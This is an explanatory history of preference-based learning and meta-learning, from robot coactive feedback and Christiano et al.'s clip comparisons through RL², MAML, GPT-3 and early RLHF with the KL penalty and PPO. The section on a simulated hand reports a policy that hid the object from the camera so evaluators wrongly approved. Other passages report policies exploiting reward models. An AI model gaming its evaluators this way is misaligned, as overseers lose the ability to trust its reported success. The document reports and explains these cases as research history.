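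Five users trained Baxter on ten tasks. On average, they needed three clicks and two adjustments of the arm per task, which took about five and a half minutes. In a separate test with 1,300 paths rated by an expert, Jain and colleagues' method averaged 0.89 on a measure of how well the robot ranked paths, where 1 is perfect. A planner with hand-written preferences averaged 0.57. A method that treated every correction as a perfect demonstration averaged only 0.45 because it accumulated contradictory examples.

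A robot that is still learning may propose a dangerous path, so users in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), a later version of this work, viewed each path in a simulator before deciding how to correct it.

### Choosing the next question

A choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, so researchers tried to make each question count. In *APRIL*, the robot considers every scoring rule consistent with the answers so far. It then picks the run $u$ with the highest value of

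$$\mathbb{E}_w[\max(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u_{\text{best}})],$$

where $u_{\text{best}}$ is the best run so far and the average is over the remaining rules. Suppose two rules remain, equally likely, and $u_{\text{best}}$ scores 5 under both. A cautious run that scores 6 under both has a value of 6. A bold run that scores 9 under one rule and 1 under the other averages only 5, but the expert will reject it if the second rule is right, so its value is $(9 + 5)/2 = 7$. The robot shows the bold run. The exact calculation is impractical for large problems, so Akrour and colleagues used an approximation.

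Wilson and colleagues tried two strategies for choosing questions. In the first, they sampled two policies that fitted the answers so far and asked about them if they behaved differently enough. In the second, they looked for the question whose answer would change the estimate most, which took about ten times as long to compute. On the hill-climbing car, it took more than 500 random questions to match the slower strategy's result with 50. On two of the four tasks, however, neither strategy did much better than random questions. In one of these, swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough.

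Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied active questioning to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). They note that people struggle to demonstrate an aggressive maneuver or give it a numerical reward. Their algorithm generates new pairs of behaviors to compare, instead of choosing from a fixed set, and picks each pair to rule out as much of the space of candidate reward functions as possible. They proved a limit on the number of questions needed. In simulated driving, the algorithm found the desired reward faster than versions that picked questions passively or from existing behavior. They also ran a study with real users.

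Choosing questions carefully takes computing time, which can leave the user waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, generated questions in batches to shorten the wait. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) addresses the same problem by asking users about features of the behavior as well as which behavior they prefer. In tests with simulated and real users, this extracted more information in less time.

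### Neural networks for both the policy and the reward

Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward function, and trained them on simulated robots and Atari games. They acknowledged that they used the same basic approach as *APRIL* and its 2014 successor, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed Wilson and colleagues'.

Earlier methods depended on hand-designed features or simple descriptions of behavior, whereas Christiano and colleagues used a neural network that could learn directly from the pixels of a game. Because people compared clips instead of whole runs, the team could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues for less than ten times the human effort. Unlike Wilson and colleagues, they did not need to start both clips from the same state. They told contractors to ignore how the robot had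 got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

Three processes run at the same time, none waiting for the others:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
2. The software selects pairs of clips from this behavior, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks one, calls it a tie, or says that the clips can't be compared.
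3. Supervised learning updates the reward model to fit the answers so far.

The first process optimizes a reward that keeps changing as the reward model is updated, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which had worked with changing rewards before.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

The reward model gives each step a reward $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is what the policy observes and $a_t$ is its action. Nobody labels individual steps, so the model has to find rewards whose sums explain which clips people prefer. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the summed rewards of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

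$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way, with the difference between two ratings predicting who will win. Training minimizes the loss

$$-\sum \big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

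where $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie, and $\mu_2 = 1 - \mu_1$. The software discards pairs that the person could not compare.

Suppose the rewards add up to 3 in one clip and 2 in the other. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $e^3/(e^3 + e^2) \approx 0.73$. This probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 would give the same answer. The comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled it to have an average of zero and a constant standard deviation.

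The basic formula also implies that people almost never make a mistake when one clip is far better. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, had already built an allowance for an expert's mistakes or lack of interest into their own method. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. In the example, 0.73 becomes 0.71. The allowance matters much more when the gap is large:

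| Difference in summed reward | Probability of choosing the better clip | With the 10% allowance | Loss if the person chooses the worse clip | With the 10% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | Over 0.999 | 0.95 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

Without the allowance, a single mistake on an obvious pair could strongly affect the reward model. The formula also assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Later researchers proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior.

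Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled predictions. To choose which pairs to show the person, they drew ten times as many as they needed and kept those for which the models' predictions of the person's answer differed most. They called this a crude approximation and wrote that ideally they would choose questions by the expected value of the answer, as *APRIL* does.

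### Results on robots and games

The first tests used eight robotics tasks, including running, swimming and balancing a pole, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each task had a standard reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the learner and used only to measure its performance. They also removed indirect clues, such as ending an episode when the robot fell over, which would have indicated that falling was bad.

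On all eight tasks, the method nearly matched RL trained on the true reward when given 700 human comparisons per task, although training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, it did slightly better than RL with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success. On most tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers were significantly better, apparently because the contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

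Each result based on human answers came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks. The contractors had precise instructions. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. The experiments therefore show that a few hundred comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already spelled out, but they provide less evidence about goals that people can't put into words.

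The method did less well on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Christiano and colleagues covered the score display so that the reward model could not read it. With the program's answers, the method matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. It often did about as well with human answers as with 40% fewer answers from the program. With human answers, it failed to pass the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the method did better with human answers than the ordinary RL algorithm did, because that algorithm rarely overtook another car by chance and so had little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

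For their last demonstrations, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and taught behavior that had no standard reward. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg after 800, and the driver in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an article about the same project, the backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while the evaluator answered questions. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a much less elegant backflip.

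Human time no longer cost far more than computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25.

### What happened when they removed parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced one component at a time, with the program answering the questions. On some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random. Together with Wilson and colleagues' mixed results, this suggests that actively choosing questions is not guaranteed to help, at least with approximate methods.

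On the robotics tasks, using single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed a while to understand any clip, and beyond that, the time they took grew roughly linearly with its length. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clip that didn't waste the initial effort of understanding it.

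The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward instead of the outcome of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. Neither approach was consistently better on Atari. The researchers had preferred comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

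The most serious failures came from collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated endlessly. The early comparisons came from a policy that played badly, and the reward model learned only part of what mattered. As the policy improved, it reached states that the reward model had not been trained on. Behavior cloning also suffers when the policy reaches states missing from the training data, but here the data is the reward model's, and training pushes the policy toward behavior that the model overrates. Collecting new comparisons throughout training lets people correct the reward model on the states the policy currently reaches, much as DAgger collects expert labels on the states the learner visits.

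### A hand that only appeared to grasp

New comparisons can't correct a mistake that the evaluator makes every time. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved.

In Pong, the reward model had failed to predict what people wanted, but here it could have predicted their answers perfectly and still rewarded the wrong behavior, because people based their answers on what the camera showed. The policy could learn this behavior without any intention to deceive, since RL strengthens whatever earns a high predicted reward. Once someone noticed that the hand was empty, the researchers were able to solve the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth.

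## 2016 to 2020: meta-learning, from robots to in-context learning

The methods described so far teach one task at a time. Hopper learned to backflip from human comparisons, but an engineer would have had to collect new comparisons to teach it a different trick. Meta-learning can reduce the amount of new data each task requires.

Meta-learning uses two loops. The inner loop adapts to one task, such as finding the way through one maze. The outer loop runs over many mazes and changes the learner so that the inner loop works better in each new maze. The idea goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis, and Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt edited a book about it, *Learning to Learn*, in 1998.

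In 2016 and 2017, researchers developed two designs that differ in where the inner loop stores what it learns. The first stores it in the network's activations, the temporary values the network computes while processing its input, and keeps the weights fixed. The second stores it by changing the weights.

### A memory that lasts across episodes

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Each trial consisted of several episodes in the same environment. The network kept its hidden state between these episodes, and the state was reset only when a new trial began in a new environment. At each step, the network received the environment's current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal showing whether the episode had ended.

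An ordinary RL algorithm, TRPO, served as the outer loop. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, it adjusted the weights $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n\right],$$

where $M$ is a randomly chosen environment and $R_i$ is the total reward in episode $i$. Because the sum covers the whole trial, a poor first episode can pay for itself if it reveals something useful for the others. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this makes exploration an implicit part of the objective, so nobody has to program it separately.

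Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind published much the same design in the same month, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They tested whether a network would give up reward to get information. Their game has 11 levers and lasts five pulls. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1, and the winning lever changes from game to game. The eleventh pays at most 1, but its payout identifies the winner (0.2 means lever 2, for example). Trying the first ten levers one by one until the winner turns up earns 11 on average. Starting with the eleventh earns an average of 0.55 from that pull and then 5 from each of the remaining four, a total of 20.55. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first and then the winning one.

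Wang and colleagues froze the weights before testing, so the network could learn the winning lever only through its activations. In related lever games, its performance fell to chance when they removed the reward from its input. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) proposed that the hidden state of such a network acts as a belief about which task it is facing, and several small experiments supported this.

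Duan and colleagues compared their network with methods mathematicians had designed for lever games. With 50 levers and 100 pulls, the network collected 84.9 on average, almost as much as the 85.2 of the Gittins index, a method with optimality guarantees. With 500 pulls, the network collected only 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the index. To find the cause, they trained the same kind of network by behavior cloning on the choices of the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found.

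They also trained a network to find a target in small mazes from camera images, with two episodes per maze. In new mazes of the same size, successful attempts took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In larger mazes, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. Sometimes the network searched the maze again in the second episode instead of using what it had found in the first. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between training runs.

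None of these tests involved a robot, but Duan and colleagues trace the underlying problem to dual control theory, a 1960 formulation in which a controller has to manage both a system and its own estimate of that system.

### Starting weights that adapt quickly

In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced MAML. Its inner loop changes the weights by standard gradient descent, which moves them a small step at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. The outer loop looks for starting weights from which a few such steps produce good results on a new task. MAML needs no special memory or network design.

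Let $L_i$ be the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ the size of the inner step. Adapting to the task changes the weights from $\theta$ to

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta),$$

and MAML minimizes the loss after this step, summed over tasks:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

In each round, MAML samples some tasks. For each task, it takes an inner step on a few examples and measures the adapted weights' loss on new examples from the same task. It then changes $\theta$ to reduce the sum of these losses. Ordinary joint training instead minimizes $\sum_i L_i(\theta)$, the loss before any adaptation.

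The two objectives can lead to very different starting points. Suppose a model has a single weight and there are two tasks:

$$L_A(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2, \qquad L_B(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3(\theta - 1)^2.$$

The best weight is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and B's loss is three times as steep. Joint training sets the total gradient, $\theta + 3(\theta - 1)$, to zero, which gives $\theta = 0.75$.

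Now let $\alpha$ be 0.25. One inner step on task A covers a quarter of the distance to the best weight. On task B, the gradient is three times as large for the same distance, so one step covers three quarters of it. The total loss after adaptation is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75\,\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\big(0.25(\theta - 1)\big)^2 \approx 0.281\,\theta^2 + 0.094\,(\theta - 1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = 0.25$.

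| Starting weight | Task A loss, before and after | Task B loss, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (joint training) | 0.281 → 0.158 | 0.094 → 0.006 | 0.375 → 0.164 |
| 0.25 (MAML) | 0.031 → 0.018 | 0.844 → 0.053 | 0.875 → 0.070 |

MAML's starting weight is more than twice as bad before the inner step but less than half as bad after it. The inner step alone corrects most of the error on task B, so it is better to start near the best weight for task A.

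The exact calculation needs second derivatives, because the outer loop differentiates an update that already contains a gradient. Finn and colleagues also tried a shortcut that leaves them out. In the example above, the shortcut gives a starting weight of 0.5 and a total loss after adaptation of 0.094, which is between the other two results. On real images the difference was much smaller. When the model had to tell apart five new kinds of object after seeing one picture of each, the full method was 48.7% accurate and the shortcut 48.1%. The shortcut also made the network's computation about a third faster.

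### Running in a new direction

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on two simulated robots: a flat, two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". In one set of tasks, the robot had to run at a randomly chosen speed, and in the other it had to run forward or backward. The robot could learn the goal only from its reward. Episodes lasted 200 time steps, and each inner gradient step used 20 episodes, or 40 for the ant's forward and backward runs.

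On the cheetah's forward and backward runs, the average return (the total reward in an episode) was −51 before adaptation. It rose to 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three. For comparison, Finn and colleagues kept the policy's weights fixed and adapted only a few extra inputs. The return with that method started at −40 and was −43 after three steps.

On both robots, MAML adapted much faster than a policy pretrained on all the tasks together. Such pretraining was sometimes worse than starting from random weights. Finn and colleagues explain that when tasks require different outputs for the same input, joint training pushes a model toward the average of those outputs. If one task is to run forward and another is to run backward, for example, a cheetah that averages the two does neither task.

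### Learning from one demonstration

Behavior cloning usually needs many demonstrations of each task. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trained a single policy that took a complete demonstration as input along with the current state. Each training example used two demonstrations of the same task, with blocks in different starting positions. The policy received the first demonstration and a state from the second, and learned to predict the action taken in that state. After training, it could attempt a new task from one demonstration without changing its weights.

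In each task, a simulated Fetch arm had to stack between 2 and 10 blocks into a particular arrangement of towers. Duan and colleagues trained the policy on 140 arrangements, each demonstrated 1,000 times by a hand-written program, and tested it on 43 others. On new arrangements that required two stacking moves, the policy succeeded 96% of the time when trained with behavior cloning and 95% with DAgger. On new arrangements that required eight moves, the rates were 24% and 18%, but the program that supplied the demonstrations succeeded only 29% of the time. Most failures came from irrecoverable accidents, such as knocking a block off the table, and few runs ended with the blocks in the wrong arrangement.

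DAgger had no clear advantage here, probably because the demonstrations already included recoveries. Duan and colleagues had added random noise to the program's actions, which pushed the arm into states it would not otherwise have reached. They found this important for behavior cloning, and it served much the same purpose as the shifted road images Pomerleau used for his van.

*One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2017) applied MAML to the same problem. The inner loop updated the policy with a gradient step on one demonstration, and the outer loop measured how well the updated policy predicted the actions in a second demonstration. In simulation, an arm had to push one of two objects to a target. After one demonstration with an object not used in training, it succeeded 85.8% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a recurrent network that was adapted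 from Duan and colleagues' work and received the demonstration as input.

Finn and colleagues also ran the experiment on a real PR2 robot, which had to put an object it was holding into the correct one of three containers. They collected 1,293 demonstrations with about 100 objects, then tested the robot on 29 new objects. With MAML, it succeeded 90% of the time. The recurrent network and a policy that received an image of the finished task each succeeded 25% of the time, because they put the object into an arbitrary container. Earlier work with policies of this kind had used at least 10,000 demonstrations, so the comparison shows that MAML does better with limited data, but not that it would still do better with more.

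The robot could also learn from video alone, without a record of the demonstrator's actions, though its success rate fell to 68%. To make this possible, the outer loop trained a loss function that needed only the images. *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning* (2018) extended the approach to videos of a person doing the task. Meta-training still required a robot demonstration for each human one. Placing objects, for example, took 1,293 of each.

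### New objects and new skills

In these experiments, the new tasks closely resembled the training tasks. The PR2 had to recognize a new bowl, but it had already learned to place things in containers. Finn and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks varied little except in the objects.

Wang and colleagues had already found that a learned strategy can depend on regularities in its training tasks. They trained some networks on pairs of levers whose chances of giving a reward added up to 1, so a result from one lever also gave information about the other. These networks did well on other pairs of this kind, but they did worse on independent levers than a network trained on independent levers.

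Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, makes it possible to test adaptation to new skills. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, trained a policy with MAML on eight tasks and tested it on five others. It reached a success rate of 21.0% on the training tasks and 13.2% on the new ones:

| New task | Success rate | Similar training task |
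|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42% | Open a door |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 20% | Sweep an object |
| Open a drawer | 4% | Close a drawer |
| Place an object on a shelf | 0% | None |
| Pull a lever | 0% | None |

The success rate on new tasks leveled off and then declined slightly while the rate on training tasks kept rising, which suggests that the starting weights became specialized. But the study was small and compared MAML only with an untrained policy, and the scores it lists for the eight training tasks average about 25%, not 21%. The low training score also makes the result hard to interpret, because a policy that hasn't mastered the training tasks has little to transfer. The study gives some evidence that MAML struggles with new skills, but it can't show how much of the problem more training or more varied tasks would solve.

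### GPT-3: pretraining as an outer loop

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its input. If a prompt contains "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a capable model continues with "pain", the French word for bread. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) studied this ability in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The paper described pretraining as the outer loop of meta-learning and introduced the term "in-context learning" for the inner loop, in which the model adapts to its input without changing its weights.

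Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into its limit of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it was 64.3% accurate with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score matched or beat the best models trained specifically on such questions. They also compared eight model sizes and found that examples often helped larger models more, which they thought might mean that larger models are better meta-learners.

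Brown and colleagues used "meta-learning" to describe the two loops, and deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or recognizes one it learned in pretraining. A model that translates "bread" after two examples may have learned nothing new and only recognized that the task was translation, since it probably saw a great deal of French in pretraining.

### Descent or likeness

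Brown and colleagues wrote that their approach was "most structurally similar to RL2", because in both, the inner loop works through activations and the outer loop changes the weights. They also cited MAML, but more generally, as part of the meta-learning literature. The groups also overlapped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an author of the papers on RL², one-shot imitation and GPT-3.

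This is less evidence of descent than it may seem, because GPT-3's training did not reuse RL²'s algorithm:

| | RL² | One-shot imitation | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Researchers generate environments | Researchers choose block arrangements | Whatever the text happens to contain |
| Outer loop's objective | Reward over a whole trial | Predict the action after one demonstration | Predict the next token |
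| Input for the inner loop | States, actions and rewards | One demonstration | Instructions and examples |
| Who gathers the information | The policy, by exploring | The demonstrator | The person who writes the prompt |

In the two robotics-related methods, researchers wrote down adaptation as the goal and chose the tasks accordingly. Nobody did this for GPT-3. Its loss function was the ordinary one for language models, and that loss can reward adaptation only because some texts contain repeated tasks. Suppose a web page lists words $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with their translations $y_1, y_2, \dots$. The part of the loss that comes from the translations is

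$$-\sum_k \log \pi(y_k \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, x_k).$$

Each term measures how well the model does a task after seeing $k-1$ examples of it. Next-token prediction on this page is therefore the same as a meta-learning objective, even though the page's author only wanted to list vocabulary.

The history also suggests that researchers discovered in-context learning in language models instead of building it in. The contributions list in Brown and colleagues' paper credits Alec Radford with first demonstrating that few-shot learning occurs in language models. It separately credits Pranav Shyam with helping to connect the work to the meta-learning literature.

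The link between GPT-3's in-context learning and earlier meta-learning is therefore best described as a similarity that people who knew the earlier work well noticed afterwards. The earlier work also extended beyond control. Brown and colleagues also compared their approach to a 2001 paper by Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell, who trained recurrent networks to learn new mathematical functions from examples. Wang and colleagues had presented their method as an extension of that paper to RL. Duan and colleagues' robot block-stacking policy relied on an attention mechanism that other researchers had developed for machine translation. Researchers began deliberately meta-training language models, with adaptation as the stated objective, after GPT-3.

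### Does in-context learning carry out gradient descent?

MAML's inner loop is gradient descent by design. Some researchers have proposed that language models do something equivalent in their activations. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, networks built around attention, which combines information from different parts of the input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent exactly.

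Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. One way to do so is to fit a line $y = wx$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error gives $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The prediction is then

$$\hat y = wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x).$$

A simplified attention layer can also compute the expression on the right. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input and uses the products to weight the earlier answers. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, gradient descent gives $w = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. The attention layer computes $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6)$, which is also 6, without storing a value for $w$.

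This proves that attention can do the calculation, but training might produce a different solution. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained such a layer on a stream of random linear problems, each with ten examples and ten input variables. The trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent and made nearly identical predictions. Its weights also matched the ones they had derived by hand, after allowing for equivalent ways of writing the same calculation. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for differences in steepness between directions.

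The experiments were much simpler than language modeling. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layers specifically to solve regression problems from examples, and left out softmax, a standard step that turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1. They hypothesized that language models use similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

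In *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi challenged the claim that real language models learn in context by gradient descent. They objected that the supporting experiments used models trained explicitly for in-context learning, whereas in language models the ability emerges from ordinary text prediction. They also argued that the hand-derived weights don't resemble those of real models. In tests on Meta's LLaMA-7B, they found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's outputs in different ways.

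The two also responded differently to the order of the examples. Order makes no difference in the formula above, because it adds the terms together. A language model's answer can change when someone rearranges the examples in its prompt. This counts against an exact match with one step on all the examples together, but it doesn't rule out every procedure resembling gradient descent. The result of taking a separate step on each example would also depend on their order. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis.

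*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists gradient descent as one of several proposed explanations of in-context learning, alongside Bayesian inference, linear regression and meta-learning. Some of these are compatible. In the Bayesian account, the model uses the examples to infer which task it has been given, much as Alver and Precup suggested for recurrent agents. A network could make that inference with or without steps that resemble gradient descent. The evidence for gradient descent is strong for small transformers trained on regression, but the explanation remains unproven for language models trained on ordinary text.

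## 2019 to 2022: learning from comparisons moves to language models

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began training language models on human comparisons of their outputs, using the method that had taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Unlike in-context learning, this method changes the model's weights.

### From robot clips to passages of text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles.

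The descent from robot control is well documented here. Three of the eight authors, Tom Brown, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also worked on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, and the group wrote that it was following that work in asking people to choose between outputs. Training went as follows:

1. GPT-2 generates four responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. Reading the prompt takes time, so four responses make better use of each reading than two.
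2. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It starts as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, because judging text requires some knowledge of language.
3. PPO, the policy gradient algorithm, trains another copy of GPT-2 to earn high scores from the reward model.
4. In "online" runs, people also judge responses from the policy as it changes, and the software periodically retrains the reward model on all the choices so far.

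If the responses have scores $r_0$ to $r_3$, the predicted probability that a person picks response $b$ is

$$\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}.$$

If four responses have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, the first has a 53% chance of being chosen. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, which the robot experiments used.

In an earlier version, labelers rated each response from 1 to 10. Their ratings drifted as the policy changed, much as TAMER's trainers had raised their standards. Good labelers also often used the scale differently from each other.

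### Staying close to the original model

A language model can output any sequence of tokens, including nonsense that the reward model scores too highly, whereas a simulated robot can only make movements that the simulator allows. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and did not limit how much training could change the policy. The policy produced text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

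They prevented this with a KL penalty. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ trains on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Suppose a response scores 2, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio is 8. The reward is then $2 - 0.1 \times 8 = 1.2$. A log-ratio of 8 means that the new policy is about 3,000 times as likely as the original model to give this exact response. Over 24 tokens, however, that requires an average increase of only 40% in the probability of each token. A response that scores 1.5 with a log-ratio of 1 earns 1.4, so it beats the first one despite its lower score.

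The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on and preserves some variety. In the style tasks, it also helped define the goal, because labelers judged only the style and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example of a model that can answer only "yes" or "no", this gives $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. DPO, a later method that trains on preferences without RL, starts from the same formula.

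The penalty came from outside the robot preference experiments. Ziegler and colleagues credit it to *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), which trained a network to predict the next note of a melody and then used RL to make it follow rules of music theory. A fixed copy of the network from before RL supplied the reference probabilities, so that the melodies would still resemble real music. The paper also applied the method to generating molecules. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) then used the penalty to train chatbots on people's reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the conversation.

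Both papers took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory that penalizes a controller for departing from a prior policy. The penalty therefore comes from control research, but it reached RLHF through work on music and chatbots.

### PPO's clipped update

PPO has a more direct connection to simulated robots. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of experience instead of discarding it after one. With ordinary policy gradients, taking several steps often changes the policy so much that it stops working.

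Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Let $A_t$ be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual behavior in that state. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range.

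Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the policy chose an action that had a probability of 0.10. If the action turned out well, raising its probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12. If it turned out badly, lowering its probability below 0.08 does not increase the objective further. The minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of a bad action has risen to 0.15, the clip does not apply, and the objective still pushes the probability back down.

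Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated control tasks, including Hopper and the cheetah. They scored a random policy as 0 and the best result on each task as 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version that used a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, because it did far worse than a random policy on the cheetah task. They also trained a simulated humanoid to run toward targets and to get up off the ground while cubes hit it.

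Ziegler and colleagues used this algorithm on text, with tokens as the actions. They also needed the KL penalty, because clipping limits only the change from one batch to the next. Ten successive updates could each raise a token's probability by 20%, which together would multiply it by more than six. The KL penalty discourages this cumulative change because it is always measured from the original model.

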